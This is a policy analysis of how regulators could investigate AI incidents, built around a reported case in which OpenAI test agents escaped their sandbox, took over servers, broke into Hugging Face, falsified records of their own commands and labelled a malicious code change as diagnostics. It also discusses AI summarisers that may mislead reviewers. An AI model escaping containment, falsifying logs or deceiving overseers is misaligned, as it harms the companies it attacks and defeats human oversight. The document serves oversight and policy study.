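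### Who would examine the logs

Better access to evidence helps only if someone in the attorney general's office can interpret it. The complaint lists eight lawyers from Bonta's office, compared with the two posts proposed for SB 53 at Cal OES. Complaints don't list technical advisers, so the state may have had expert help too.

Bonta is also setting up an AI accountability unit. The Criterion AI, an anonymous blog and a weak source, reports that he spoke of "beefing up" his office's expertise and that legislators were considering a bill to require such a program. No reliable figure for the unit's staff or budget seems to be public. Lawyers who specialise in AI would write better subpoenas, but the office would still need people who can analyse agent transcripts.

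Some attorneys general employ their own technologists. In 2025 California's privacy agency and several attorneys general formed a consortium of privacy regulators to share expertise and resources. Their specialists could trace what personal information the agents had taken from Hugging Face, but would be less useful for explaining why a model trained to be persistent had ignored its limits. Sharing expertise would still suit AI incidents well, because 15 states investigating the same intrusion could all use one good analysis of the logs.

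Attorneys general have also looked to the companies for help. In November 2025 those of North Carolina and Utah announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. Nine months later Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, nonetheless signed the letter accusing OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct".

The greater risk is that officials learn from OpenAI what a normal test looks like. If a company explains that all developers run hacking tests with their usual filters off, an official might accept this without asking whether those developers also connect their test machines to a shared server. A company that helps draft voluntary safeguards can steer them toward what it already does. Companies know much that officials need to learn, so excluding them completely would be wasteful. But an office shouldn't use a company's staff to interpret evidence about that company or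 a competitor.

Attorneys general can avoid part of the problem by hiring expert witnesses for individual cases, as they do in lawsuits over medicines and financial fraud. An expert on AI agents would cost little compared with the penalties at stake. The supply of experts is limited, though, because many people with the right experience work for AI developers, used to, or hope to. Hiring an expert only after sending the subpoena is also a mistake, because the subpoena may not have requested the most important records.

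### Delay, harm and candor

Lawsuits are slow. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, and the case could take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court upheld the penalties six years later. If this case takes as long, OpenAI will have replaced its current models well before it ends, and the engineers who remember the June alerts may have left. Bonta could ask for a temporary order in the meantime, but he would have to persuade a judge that the danger is urgent.

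Attorneys general don't always have to wait for serious harm before acting. The first letter went out within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and a subpoena doesn't require a death or a billion-dollar loss. Bonta's investigators asked about incidents that had hurt nobody and learned that there were more than 80. But an attorney general needs a reason to start asking. In this case, Hugging Face supplied one by announcing that an AI system had broken in. Without that announcement, the other incidents might have stayed private too.

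The effect on candor is more worrying. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own October disclosure about disabled monitoring against it, along with the company's later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may now advise against publishing similar findings. But voluntary candor was already limited if the state's figures are right, since OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of its known incidents before the lawsuit. The investigation also produced a figure that OpenAI had not volunteered.

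Alabama's subpoena could also discourage employees from raising concerns inside the company. The state demanded the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. An engineer who expects a written warning to put their name in a government file may mention the problem only in conversation, or not at all, even though Alabama had joined the other states in demanding that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers. Employees who raised concerns would be valuable witnesses, but Alabama could have asked for the warnings first with the names removed, and then sought the names of the few people it needed to interview.

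## Borrowing expertise from outside investigators and auditors

An agency that can't interpret agent transcripts could rely on outside experts. Independent researchers have already examined the Hugging Face intrusion, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and the American and British governments employ their own model testers. How much a regulator could learn from any of these experts depends largely on who chooses the questions they investigate.

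### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine

OpenAI brought in the outside reviewers itself and agreed the terms with them on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the hacking test contributed. Six of these resemble questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

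OpenAI also chose the period the reviewers examined, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It starts when, by OpenAI's account, agents first took control of the software server, and ends when Hugging Face locked them out. It excludes the sightings in May and the takeover of a research cluster on 19 July. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue falls inside the period, but the reviewers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs or how far the security breach extended.

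METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. That amount is nearly two-thirds of the yearly budget proposed for SB 53 work at Cal OES. A state that wanted a similar review would have to pay for model access or accept it free from the company under investigation.

The three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices, read unredacted transcripts and spoke in depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the reviewers could not run it to test whether it would do the same thing again.

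### The discovery on the third visit

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the reviewers checked how much these transcripts left out. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They could match only three of the 15 messages to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

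OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time they traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent, although a few matches were tentative.

The investigators didn't learn until this third visit, in mid-August, that agents had successfully falsified records of their own commands. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The falsified records are the best evidence that OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion to California, and the public might never have learned of them if OpenAI had ended the review a week earlier. OpenAI was unusually cooperative, but a regulator can't count on being invited back for a third visit.

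The reviewers also depended on OpenAI's technology. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the reviewers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although other copies had taken part in the attack. The model's analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agents under study. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labeled it as temporary diagnostics. The copy that summarized the episode did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the behavior might be less worrying because other agents had approved it.

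Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They also ran out of time and left much of its output unread, including most of the results of its search for agents evading security checks.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers said nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions they noted in the text. One of those redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which a regulator would particularly want to know.

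METR also needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, but a regulator reading the review should know that the reviewers had a reason to avoid offending the company.

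| What a regulator would ask | What the review established |
|---|---|
| What had OpenAI told the agents to do? | To exploit one specified flaw in each exercise, with a warning that other methods would fail; the full wording is not public |
| Did agents try to deceive people at OpenAI? | The reviewers found no strong evidence, but could have missed it |
| Did any agent warn a human? | None did; a few briefly considered it |
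| How strong was the sandbox? | Not examined |
| When did OpenAI know about the escapes? | Not examined |
| How did training produce this behavior? | Not examined |
| Would the repaired test environment hold? | Not examined |

Another outsider, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, may have examined some of the missing subjects. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its key findings and help identify changes that would reduce future risk. But OpenAI was CrowdStrike's client, so officials can't assume they could see CrowdStrike's work or question its staff.

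According to The Decoder, METR wants broader access in future investigations, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would help answer the question about training, but the company would still have to agree.

### Illinois's yearly audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident.

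The act, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't require the state to approve the choice. An auditor that hopes to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient, even without a forbidden financial interest.

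Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting. Accountants have had decades to agree on what a good financial audit involves, but no comparable agreement exists on how to audit a frontier model's safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to develop the expertise.

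The audit may not cover incident reporting. The act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the developer's published safety framework and related duties. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so on the most natural reading, an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported everything it should have.

The act's clause on federal substitutes gives some support for a broader reading. It calls for audits of incident reporting at least equivalent to those "required by this Act", which suggests the legislators thought Illinois's own audits would cover incident reports. A court that adopted this reading would still have to explain why the legislators wrote "this Section" in the provision that creates the audit.

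Even on the narrow reading, an audit could reveal a lot. The safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must follow its framework, so an auditor can check whether it did. If OpenAI's framework had required staff to pass reports of escaped agents to senior leaders, an auditor could have asked why the May and June sightings never reached the people who restarted the tests. The auditor could also check whether the developer sent the state its regular summaries of risk from internal use, because Section 10 requires those too.

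Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Their report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any significant departures from the requirements, describe the information they reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. An official could use these details to judge how thorough the audit was, unless the developer redacts them.

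The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact it. The developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

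The attorney general may be able to get the full report another way, such as by subpoena. The act requires developers to keep an unredacted copy, and exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. But an official who needs a subpoena to read the auditor's most important findings will probably get them too late to deal with an urgent danger.

### The White House accord's auditors

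Six companies expect to have auditors much sooner than Illinois requires. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

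We can learn little from that deadline about how useful the audits will be. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date to finish. The White House list of commitments she reproduces doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need or what they must examine. Each company will also form an internal safety team and set minimum standards for its technical controls.

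None of the listed commitments requires anyone to send the auditors' findings to a federal or state government. The only compliance review they include is by an independent committee of each company's board, which the companies "aim" to convene by 31 January 2027. A company could show its audit to officials voluntarily, but no company seems to have publicly promised to do so. This could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

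| | METR and Redwood review | Illinois audit | White House accord audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider? | OpenAI | The developer | The company |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI and the reviewers, by agreement | State law | Not specified in the published commitments |
| Does it cover the handling of incidents? | No | Yes, as far as the safety framework does | Not specified |
| What does government receive? | The published version | A redacted report | No findings, under the published commitments |

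Separately, the federal task force that oversees the accord told AI companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said the immediate cause was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The instruction is weaker than a law with a defined trigger and a penalty, but federal officials may learn of incidents that California's law doesn't require developers to report. They could then compare a company's report with its auditor's findings, but only if the company also gave them the audit.

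### Government testers in the US and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious place for a state to seek help. It has agreements to test leading developers' models, so its staff should understand much of the technical evidence in an incident report. All three states may send it reports. Cal OES could ask the center whether an agent's behavior looked like deception, or what else a model with the same skills might be able to do.

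The center might not be able to get any more evidence than Cal OES. Its testing agreements are voluntary and may not cover logs from an incident. The state laws also don't require the center to assess a report that a state sends it.

The center's independence is now in doubt as well. It seems to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff are reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration opposes state AI laws, so a state that relied on the center to decide whether an event was reportable would be relying on officials whose superiors may not want the state's law to exist. The center's technical advice could still be sound, but a state would need someone who could judge whether it was.

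The UK AI Security Institute also has relevant experience, having published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behavior during cyber testing, which Wijk and colleagues refer to. Because it has investigated such an event itself, it should know which records to ask for.

But the British government set up the institute to do research, not to regulate, and the institute has depended on companies' cooperation to test their models. American states would also find it harder to use, because California and Illinois do not list foreign governments among the permitted recipients of incident reports, though New York's broader wording might include them. A state could still ask the institute general questions, such as how to tell whether a set of transcripts is complete, without sharing a confidential report.

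### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees willing to explain what the records mean. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

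A week later, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers said in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they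 feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. It's also unclear whether Korbak's messages to METR concerned the Hugging Face review. A company needs rules about sensitive information, especially when staff deal with outsiders studying its most dangerous models. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff may now say less to an outside investigator because they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong.

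The Illinois act would only partly protect an employee in this position. From January 2027, it will bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who disclose a serious danger or a violation of the act to state or federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside auditors or evaluators. An engineer who told an auditor about an unreported escape might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even though the state requires the company to have an auditor.

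### What an agency can't borrow

An agency needs someone who knows what to ask investigators like Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, but it does not need a staff of them. When a company supplies 285 transcripts, that person should ask how it selected them and what share of the relevant activity they contain. An official without this knowledge might have accepted the reviewers' early August draft as complete, although the reviewers had warned that they lacked enough data to be confident. A knowledgeable official should also be able to tell from an Illinois audit if the auditor never spoke to the team that ran the tests.

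An agency also has to judge conflicts of interest itself. Banning every connection to the companies would leave very few candidates, so it makes more sense to consider what each investigator stands to lose. A nonprofit that needs a company's cooperation for its next study may soften a criticism, and an auditor may worry about losing next year's contract. The agency could ask a second expert to check the most sensitive findings, or use a model from a company uninvolved in the incident to read the transcripts.

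When an agency relies on outside investigators, control over the scope of their work is the hardest thing to replace. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded most of what an enforcement agency would want to know, including what the company's staff knew and whether its repairs worked. Illinois law sets the scope of the state's audits but doesn't let the agency add a question about a particular incident. California could hire its own consultants, but SB 53 would give them no more right to see the May transcripts than Cal OES has.

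## How the reporting rules could be changed

California's legislature appears to have ended its 2026 session without amending SB 53, and Newsom's September executive order asked officials only for recommendations. New York and Illinois don't seem to have changed their definitions of a reportable incident since July either. Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

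- The **FRONTIER Act** would make developers report incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The clauses discussed here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.
- The **SAFE AI Act** is still an outline. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises mandatory incident reporting and emergency power to stop dangerous models, but doesn't define an incident.
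- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Requiring approval before release would not have stopped OpenAI's research model, because the company was still testing it. Independent monitors inside AI companies, who would evaluate risks and report them, would suit that case better. Schiff (2026) called this idea promising in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

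### A trigger that doesn't wait for harm

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Developers would also have to report events that change what the government knows about risk, such as an unexpected result, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard.

The FRONTIER Act keeps California's clauses on catastrophic harm and deception, but drops the requirement of a death or injury from the clauses on unauthorized access to weights and loss of control. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably also the takeover of its software server, which it discovered on 5 July. The report on the takeover would have been due within 72 hours, on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet and three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

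However, the bill doesn't define loss of control. The term arguably covers both an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that copies itself to a rented server. Covino and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want Congress to ask AI companies how often a model acted outside its authorized boundary. Their examples are escaping a sandbox, entering a system without permission, obtaining credentials it wasn't issued, disabling monitoring, and changing its own permissions. This would make a better definition, because an engineer can check each example without deciding what the model intended.

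OpenAI has proposed a narrower change. On 21 August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of these incidents, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, covers behavior that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion but doesn't cover an outsider stealing OpenAI's weights. It covers events inside OpenAI's own network only if "could" includes attacks that never reached another organisation.

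| Event in which nobody is hurt | State laws now | OpenAI's definition | FRONTIER Act, July text | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals model weights | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model leaves its sandbox and an engineer stops it | Only with deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | Possibly | Probably | Covered, as a failed safeguard |
| Agents take over the developer's own server | Same | Possibly | Probably | Covered, as a failed safeguard |
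| A model breaks into another company and takes its data | Same | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A test reveals unexpected hacking ability | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row is the hardest to turn into law, because a test result isn't an event in the ordinary sense. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from June that would require reports of dangerous capabilities. Such a requirement could lead companies to look less hard for capabilities they would have to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of this problem with any duty that depends on a company's own risk assessment, and they propose a minimum standard for the assessment. Capabilities also change gradually, so a regular summary may suit them better than an incident report.

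### Cover for internal use

The state definitions already apply to models in internal use, but officials have no regular view of those models beyond a summary that the company writes. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports over reports tied to a release, partly because a release date gives staff a reason to rush. Covino and colleagues suggest extending Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework to the moment a company starts using a model internally. They also want a common standard for reporting on the means, motives and opportunities a model has to cause harm by itself.

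The FRONTIER Act would keep the states' quarterly summaries. It would also require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside verifier licensed by the under secretary. The verifier could see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems, including those for internal use. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the company and the under secretary at the same time, whereas the Illinois audit lets the developer redact the report before officials see it. The company would still choose its own verifier, but a verifier that was too lenient could lose its licence.

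Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to also include language on containing AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor for serious incidents, but the request, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, doesn't mention reporting them to Cal OES. Monitoring would still have addressed a failure in the July tests, on which OpenAI was not using its software for reading models' reasoning. But unless the law also changed what triggers a report, a developer could detect an intrusion, stop it and keep it private.

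Cost is the main objection. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, although he also thought they might be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point when it resisted state rules in 2025.

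A threshold can protect small companies, but revenue is a poor way to set it because a laboratory can spend billions on a dangerous model before it has many customers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, therefore counts spending as well. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue could miss a well-funded start-up that the federal bill would cover.

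### A short notice first, a full report later

In Arnold and Llerena's two-step version, the company would have to submit the full account once it had resolved the incident, or when officials asked for it. CSIS recommends deadlines that depend on how serious the harm is.

The FRONTIER Act requires a quick first notice but does not clearly require a follow-up report. Its predecessor, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, gave companies 15 days to report, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The FRONTIER Act, released in July, shortened that to 72 hours. The notice must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A company can amend the notice "as necessary", but the reporting clauses set no deadline for a final version. The under secretary could fix this, because the bill lets the office require additional information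 by regulation.

The bill would penalize late reports much more heavily. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that reports 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's maximum for the same delay might be $1 million. The federal penalty would also apply to every frontier developer, whereas the states can fine only large ones.

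A two-step system requires companies to file a second report, and officials will sometimes act on a first notice that is wrong. In July, OpenAI would probably have given the wrong motive for the attack in its first notice. That mistake would have done little harm in the first few days, but it would matter more if OpenAI didn't have to correct it, so the second report should be mandatory.

### Power to demand records

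Arnold and Llerena want investigative powers for cases where a report raises more questions than it answers. After the summer's incidents, Arnold repeated the point at a panel discussion and, according to LawAI, called voluntary reports from AI companies "insufficient". Regulators can add questions to every company's form, but they can't know in advance which logs will matter in a particular case, so an agency needs the power to order an individual company to produce them.

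The cheapest of these powers is requiring a company to preserve evidence from the moment it learns of an incident. This costs little more than storage, and it might have saved the message board that OpenAI wiped in July. Ordering a company to hand over logs is more expensive, because an agency has to read them and keep them safe. The right to run a model again is the most useful power for finding causes, but it could also do the most harm if used badly, so an agency should rerun models on the company's premises.

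The SAFE AI Act would go beyond records and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer. The evaluators would see problems while staff still remembered them. But they might come to share the company's view of what is normal, so their agency would need to rotate them or have someone else check their work.

Companies will object that investigators turn an effort to learn from incidents into a prosecution. A legislature could reduce that fear by letting the agency that receives the reports demand records but not impose fines, and by limiting what it may pass to prosecutors.

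### Rules an agency can update

Arnold and Llerena consider a narrow rulemaking power essential because the value of a report changes over time. For example, everyone should hear about the first time an agent leaves notes for other agents, but by the hundredth time officials may understand the behavior well enough to stop collecting reports of it. OpenAI has made a similar argument about national standards, writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place", according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*.

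The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so the under secretary could drop companies from the system but not add any. As CSIS points out, more efficient training might give smaller models the abilities of today's largest ones. If that happens, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The bill's rulemaking section also does not mention the definition of a critical safety incident.

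Rulemaking is also slow. In July 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the federal cyber incident reporting law, CISA's rule implementing it was still not in force. A legislature that wants faster changes could write a broad definition of a reportable incident into the statute and let the agency exempt events it no longer needs to know about. Companies would then have to report those events while the agency decided whether to exempt them.

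### Wider sharing

Once a company has reported information to one agency, sharing it with others takes comparatively little work. Arnold and Llerena object in particular to state laws that restrict who may see the summaries of risk from internal use. Those summaries may contain the first sign of a national security problem, and a state agency is the least able to act on it.

They would also let governments warn companies with the same weakness and, where it is safe, the public. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so an American agency could learn about incidents that developers reported only in the EU.

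Covino and colleagues propose a common format for warnings about attacks by AI agents, and an exchange through which the main model and cloud providers would work together to detect and disrupt such agents. In July, Modal, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. A shared warning about the takeover at Modal on 9 July could have reached Hugging Face two days before the break-in, but only if someone at Modal had recognised that an AI agent was responsible.

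Each additional recipient increases the risk that a report will leak, and a leaked report about an unpatched flaw can help an attacker. Leaving the company's name out of a technical warning would protect the developer's reputation but would still reveal the flaw. It is sensible to tell the software's maker about a flaw first, then companies at risk, then everyone. The FRONTIER Act limits access to officials with a specific need to know, but lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, including those about models in internal use.

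### How many analysts a broad trigger would need

The usual objection to a broad trigger is that a small office would drown in reports. Whether it would depends mostly on how many reports the office investigates fully. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- Five developers file reports. Under the present state definition they send two a year between them.
- Under a broad trigger, each developer reports 80 incidents a year. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least that often during testing, though over what period is unclear.
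- A full investigation takes 200 hours. The three outside reviewers spent 18 person-days at OpenAI, or 144 hours, and the rest allows for preparation and writing.
- An analyst has 1,600 hours a year for this work, and each post costs $309,000, half of the yearly amount proposed for SB 53 at Cal OES.
- If the office sorts reports by severity, it screens each one in two hours, gives 60 of them a 20-hour review, and fully investigates 10.

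| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger, everything investigated | Broad trigger, sorted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| Screening | None | None | 800 hours |
| Closer reviews | None | None | 1,200 hours |
| Full investigations | 400 hours | 80,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Total | 400 hours | 80,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Analysts needed | 0.25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Yearly staff cost | $77,000 | $15.5 million | $773,000 |

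Sorting reports cuts the work by 95 percent, so an office could handle 200 times as many reports as it gets under the narrow trigger with 10 times the staff. That would take 2.5 posts, compared with the two in California's proposed budget, but the people in those two posts also have to read the risk summaries. If the office received 16 summaries a year and spent 20 hours on each, the extra 320 hours would bring the total to 2.7 posts.

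The number of analysts the office needs depends more on the number of serious cases than on the total number of reports, because one full investigation takes as long as screening 100 reports. If developers sent 4,000 reports a year instead of 400, and the number of serious cases stayed the same, the office would need seven analysts. That would be a real increase, but the office would still be small for a federal regulator.

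Two costs could make this estimate too low, the first of which is computing. The outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, so ten investigations on that scale would cost $4 million, about five times the analysts' pay. Most incidents will leave far fewer transcripts to read, but a budget that covers only salaries would still be far too low.

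The second is timing. Three analysts have about 400 working hours a month between them. If five serious reports arrived in one month, as could easily have happened last summer, the office would have 1,000 hours of work. It would need contracts with outside investigators before the incidents happened, because negotiating during an incident takes time and gives the company more influence over the scope of the investigation.

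Sorting also works only if the reports contain enough information. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, so a company's opinion that an incident is minor isn't reliable. The form should instead ask whether the model left its test environment, whose systems it reached, whether it obtained credentials, and whether it is still running. The office could also fully review 20 randomly chosen reports that it had screened out. At 20 hours each, this would take 400 hours, or a quarter of a post, and would show how often the screening missed something important.

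### What older reporting systems show

American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send about 100,000 confidential safety reports a year to a system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried collecting them itself in 1975, but handed the job to NASA the next year because people were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

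The system shows that people will report near misses in large numbers when they have something to gain. But it protects individuals, who may lose their livelihood over a mistake, and companies have different motives. A closer equivalent for AI would let engineers report directly and confidentially, without waiting for their employer's lawyers. Someone on the team that saw agents using a message board in May could then have told an outsider. If the rules had exclusions like the FAA's, OpenAI would get no protection for the July intrusion, which harmed another company, but might get some for reporting the events in May.

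Protection could also help in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch argue for stronger incentives to report voluntarily, along with a broader reading of the legal duty to report. They point out that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

US medical device rules are an example of a broad mandatory reporting trigger. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries, and about malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. These malfunctions are near misses, so a legal duty to report near misses is workable. However, the FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, far too many to investigate individually.

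Even so, many problems never reached the agency. In 1986 congressional investigators found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Congress did not require hospitals to report them until 1990. The equivalent for AI would be a way for victims such as Hugging Face to report attacks, which they may notice before the developer does.

The FDA went too far in trying to reduce the volume of reports. It let some device manufacturers report certain malfunctions in bulk, in summaries the public couldn't see. In 2019 Kaiser Health News found that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016, and the FDA ended the practice. An AI agency could reasonably accept routine events in batches, but it should publish the counts and keep the individual records.

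Crash reporting for automated vehicles is probably the nearest precedent, because it covers a few companies that have a new technology and much better data than their regulator. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report serious crashes within a day and send an update ten days later. In about the first ten months, they reported 130 crashes involving highly automated vehicles, and nobody was hurt in 108 of them. When an industry is small, a regulator can handle a reporting rule that covers mostly harmless events.

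The same release listed 392 crashes involving simpler driver assistance, of which Tesla accounted for 273. Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often depended on customers to report crashes, so the figures couldn't be used to compare how dangerous the cars were. AI incident counts will have the same problem, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than one that does little monitoring. Officials who treat a high count as proof of bad behavior would discourage monitoring.

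An agency that receives a three-sentence report about an AI agent needs access to the logs so it can check whether the report leaves out anything important. For example, in October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA were on time but left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could check the reports because there was video of the crash.

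The most recent example of a reporting system under strain is Japan's privacy regulator, which received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). If each report took two hours to screen, the regulator would have needed about 19 people screening full time over that period. The regulator covers the whole economy, so frontier developers alone would not produce this many reports. But AI may have contributed to many of the breaches, and an AI reporting office that also took reports from victims could face a similar surge just when its advice was most needed.

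### State or federal rules

Arnold and Llerena think the federal government will usually have to lead when an incident affects national security. States often lack the resources and expertise, and they lack the political legitimacy to make national security decisions for the country. A single federal office would also be cheaper. Under the assumptions above, it would need 2.5 analysts to screen and investigate 400 reports, while California, New York and Illinois would need 7.5 in total if each did the same work separately.

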